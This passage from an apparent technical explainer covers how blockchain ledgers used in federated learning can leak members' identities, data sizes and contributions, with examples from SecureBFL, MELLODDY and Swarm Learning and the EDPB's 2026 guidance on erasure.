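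Paying members for the quality of their data can also reveal how useful each member's data is. The Shapley value, from game theory, measures a member's contribution as the average improvement it brings across every possible order of joining. Suppose a model is 50% accurate without anyone's data, 70% with A's, 60% with B's and 80% with both. A adds 20 points whether it joins first or second, and B adds 10. If these scores were published, B's competitors would learn that its data is half as useful as A's for this task.

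Computing such scores also conflicts with secure aggregation, because comparing a group's result with and without one member isolates that member's contribution. With ten members there are 1,024 possible groups, and *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) notes that most practical approximations assume access to individual datasets or gradients. Members could compute their own scores, but they would then have to prove that they had not exaggerated them.

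FLEDGE pays all benign clients equally, which hides the size of their data, but its scores show whose models are unusual. A children's hospital among hospitals for adults could be grouped alone, lose its reward and appear on a permanent list of malicious clients. A server that made the same mistake could correct its records.

### From an address to an institution

Ledgers often identify members by an address, a random-looking string derived from a cryptographic key. The address is a pseudonym, but a reader can often link it to an institution using events outside the ledger. Suppose a public ledger lists five addresses. One first appears in April, when hospital D announced that it was joining. Another shows no activity for three weeks in March, when a newspaper reported a computer failure at E. The reader has now identified two of the five without breaking any cryptography, and the payments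 may identify the rest.

Other companies may know from the start who owns a blockchain address. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, notes in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that wallets and other intermediaries can collect users' network addresses even though the ledger doesn't store them. European rules also require crypto-asset businesses to keep records of customers' identities and transactions for at least five years after the business relationship ends. A hospital that buys tokens from an exchange to pay its fees therefore leaves a record there linking it to its blockchain address.

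Once someone links an address to a hospital, they can attribute every past and future entry under that address to that hospital. A hospital could use a new address each round, but the contract has to recognise each one as authorised. If the contract's owner publicly removes one address and adds another on the same day, readers can link the two. Payments from several addresses into one account would also link them.

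### Hashes and commitments

Developers often try to avoid these problems by storing only hashes. *SecureBFL* (Vansnick, Collier and Mahmoudi, 2025), for example, keeps models outside the blockchain and records only each model's location and a hash of its weights. The hash makes any change to the stored model detectable, but it is much less reliable at keeping the content secret.

Suppose D records the hash of its patient count. Hashing the same input always gives the same output, so anyone can hash every number from 0 to 10,000 in well under a second and see which result matches. A model update with a million entries has far too many possible values to guess, but someone who already has a copy of a file can still confirm that it is the one D used. If D records a hash of its whole dataset every week and the hash stays the same, anyone can also tell that D has had no new patients.

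Adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents guessing as long as the salt stays secret. If D puts the salt on the ledger too, an attacker can add it to every guess. The EDPB says hashes without a salt or secret key are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public blockchain.

A commitment with added randomness can hide its content even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. In the earlier RoFL example ($g^w h^r$ with $g = 2$ and $h = 3$, modulo 23), an entry of 3 with the random number 2 gave the commitment 3. If D used the same scheme for its weekly count of new patients, 5 patients with the random number 10 would also give the commitment 3, because $2^5 \times 3^{10} \equiv 3$. In this small example, every count from 0 to 10 matches the commitment for exactly one random number from 0 to 10. An attacker therefore can't check a guess at the count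 without the random number, which D keeps secret.

D can later reveal both numbers to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. D can't convincingly claim a different count unless it can find the exponent that turns 2 into 3. That is easy with numbers this small, so real systems use large groups, often elliptic curves. A break of the kind suggested in December 2026 would let D lie about the count it had committed to, but it would not expose the count, because D, unlike RoFL's clients, publishes only the commitment.

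Even a perfect commitment hides only its content. The entry still shows that a certain address recorded something at a certain time.

### A recorded update can still be poisoned

Some designers also promise that a blockchain will stop poisoning. A signed entry can prove that an address sent a particular update and that nobody altered it afterwards, but an attacker can sign a poisoned update just as easily. Vansnick and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier system, which guarantees that the models members send and receive are identical but not that they were free of poisoning when sent.

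Their own defence is a test of the model's error. Devices form small groups and combine their models by secret sharing. The system accepts a group's model if its error is at most 5% above the shared model's, and never more than 0.08 above it. With a shared error of 0.60, for instance, the limit is 0.63. The experiments also included a version in which an ordinary central server applied the test to individual models, without a blockchain. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with 18 clients, 6 of them malicious in the attacks:

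| System | No attack | Random poisoning | Targeted poisoning | Data sent, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central server, no test | 84.5% | 17.1% | 75.5% | 7.8 GB |
| Central server with test | 83.8% | 81.8% | 76.6% | 7.8 GB |
| Blockchain with test | 84.0% | 81.3% | 84.3% | 48.1 GB |

The test accounted for nearly all of the protection against random poisoning, and the blockchain version sent about six times as much data for the same protection. The blockchain version did better against targeted poisoning, but it also tested groups of three instead of individual models, so the experiment doesn't establish that the ledger caused the improvement. A test of overall error would also miss a backdoor that leaves ordinary answers unchanged.

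A ledger can still help after an attack. If each hospital records a commitment to its update on the ledger in every round, the consortium can later require the hospitals to open their commitments to an auditor. This would recover some of the evidence that masks hide, but the hospitals would have to keep their old updates. They would also have to prove during training that each commitment matched the masked update they sent, because otherwise an attacker could commit to an honest update and send a poisoned one.

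### What MELLODDY's members could see

MELLODDY was a three-year European project in which ten competing drug companies trained models to predict how chemical compounds behave. The companies contributed data on about 20 million compounds and treated most of it as trade secrets. Before the first run, Bio-IT World's *MELLODDY Using Federated Learning To Improve Drug Development* (2019) reported that members would be able to request a log of all activities after each run, and compared the planned ledger to a bank statement. In *Maximizing Drug Discovery Success With Machine Learning*, Galtier told Technology Networks that the project would use Substra on Hyperledger Fabric, open-source software for permissioned blockchains.

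By Oldenhof and colleagues' account, the finished platform limited what the companies could learn from one another:

- **Visible to all members:** the algorithms, the definitions of the performance measures and the test results, which the platform made anonymous.
- **Held by the coordinating software:** metadata about the operations, which the project classed as non-sensitive, and permissions.
- **Kept within each company:** its data, its complete models and the list connecting column numbers to the names of its laboratory tests.
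- **Sent to the aggregation server:** masked updates only.

The masks followed Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol with two changes. The companies added a mask that they all knew but the server didn't, so the server could not read even the sum. They also left out the secret sharing that handles dropouts, because every company had to stay connected throughout.

This requirement shows how sensitive the record of who took part was. The project's risk analysis found that an attacker who could read one company's update could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in its data. From the sum, a member might still learn that some company had used the compound, but not which one, as long as all ten took part in every round. If one company left and the signs of the compound disappeared, its competitors would know that the compound was in that company's data. A ledger that dated each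 departure would make this attack easier. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract under which companies join or leave only in groups.

It is less clear how much MELLODDY relied on its ledger. VentureBeat's *Major pharma companies including Novartis and Merck build federated learning platform* reported that a private blockchain provided traceability, but Oldenhof and colleagues write only that the coordinating software could run either centrally or on a ledger. The companies had other reasons for trust, including an outside security audit and a rule that at least three of them review every later change to the code.

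Substra has since dropped the ledger. Its developers archived the blockchain component, *hlf-k8s*, in February 2024 and removed mentions of the distributed mode from the documentation for version 0.35.0, according to Substra's *Releases*.

### Swarm Learning's different use of a ledger

Swarm Learning, which Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues introduced for medical data, replaces the central coordinator with a permissioned blockchain. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* explains that a smart contract admits new members and elects a member to merge the models, and that this role passes from member to member during training. Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues used data from more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays, and their models outperformed those trained at single sites.

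*Direct prediction of genetic aberrations from pathology images in gastric cancer*, a later study, used three computers that stored metadata about each synchronisation on an Ethereum blockchain and exchanged model weights directly with one another. The blockchain recorded the state of training but, unlike secure aggregation, did not hide each participant's weights from the others. A hospital that joins such a network because it has no central server should therefore ask who receives its weights before they are merged.

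The study weighted each participant by the amount of data it contributed, as did *SwarmMAP*, which trained models across three institutions to identify cell types. If a network logs those weights, or bases payments on them, members can compare the sizes of one another's datasets.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, and requires organisations to delete it once they no longer need it. The address of an individual patient or doctor can be personal data, and so can an entry that lets someone identify a patient, such as a weekly count that rises by one. A hospital's address is not automatically personal data, because a hospital is not a person.

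Under the guidelines the EDPB adopted on 7 July 2026, technical impossibility is not an excuse. If an organisation doesn't need to keep personal data for the whole life of a blockchain, it should not write the data there unless it can later prevent anyone from identifying the person. This applies to users' identifiers as well as the content of entries. Encrypting the data does not solve the problem permanently, because encrypted personal data is still personal data and any encryption may eventually fail.

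The practical solution is to delete the information needed to interpret the ledger entry. Suppose a hospital stores a patient's consent form on its own computers and puts a commitment to it on the ledger. If the patient withdraws, the hospital deletes the form and the random number used to make the commitment. Nobody can then recover the form from the commitment, or even recognise which form it was made from. A salted hash works similarly once the hospital deletes the salt, but only while the hash function remains secure. The EDPB counts the salted hash as personal data and in one passage advises against putting hashed data on a blockchain at all.

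Deleting a form does not remove the patient's influence from the shared model. FLEDGE makes this harder to fix because it stores every version of the model unencrypted on the ledger. A consortium could train a new model without the patient's records, but the old versions would remain.

The EDPB's guidelines allow a public blockchain when the purpose requires public access. A hospital consortium's attendance record seems unlikely to meet that test. Some respondents to the public consultation complained that the guidelines "ban public blockchains", but the EDPB (2026) dismissed this in its consultation report as unrelated to the guidelines' substance.

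### Recording less

The EDPB tells organisations to favour permissioned blockchains, mainly because they make it clearer who is responsible for the data. They also stop the insurer and the journalist in the hospital example from reading the chain, but a competitor that is a member can still read it, and any member can leak its copy.

| Remedy | What readers can still learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
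| Permissioned ledger | Members see all the shared entries | Members may be competitors |
| Contents kept off the ledger | Who wrote an entry, and when | Somebody has to store and protect the contents |
| Zero-knowledge audit | That an approved member obeyed a rule, and when | More computation, and harder to trace an attacker |
| Public log of approved code | Which programs may process the data | Does not show who contributed |

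Keeping contents off the ledger makes it possible to delete them, and also using commitments prevents readers from checking guesses about them. A zero-knowledge audit also hides which member posted an entry. A hospital would post a commitment to its update with a proof that the hospital belongs to the consortium and that the update is within the size limit, much as patients do in AnoFel. Readers would still see four entries instead of five in a week when one hospital was absent. The EDPB also warns that whatever replaces an identifier may itself be personal data.

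The public log in Google's trusted hardware system for Gboard lists only the programs allowed to process people's data. Google adds entries when it approves new software. Publishing plain hashes of these programs is harmless because the programs are meant to be public. The log doesn't record who contributed data or when, so it can't settle disputes about payment.

Five hospitals could use part of this design without a blockchain. They could keep a shared, signed log of the software version, the aggregation rule and changes in membership, which they rarely need to hide from one another. For each round, a hospital could also collect a signed receipt from the others and keep it in its own files. The receipt would prove the hospital's contribution in a dispute, and the hospital could delete it when the contract ended.
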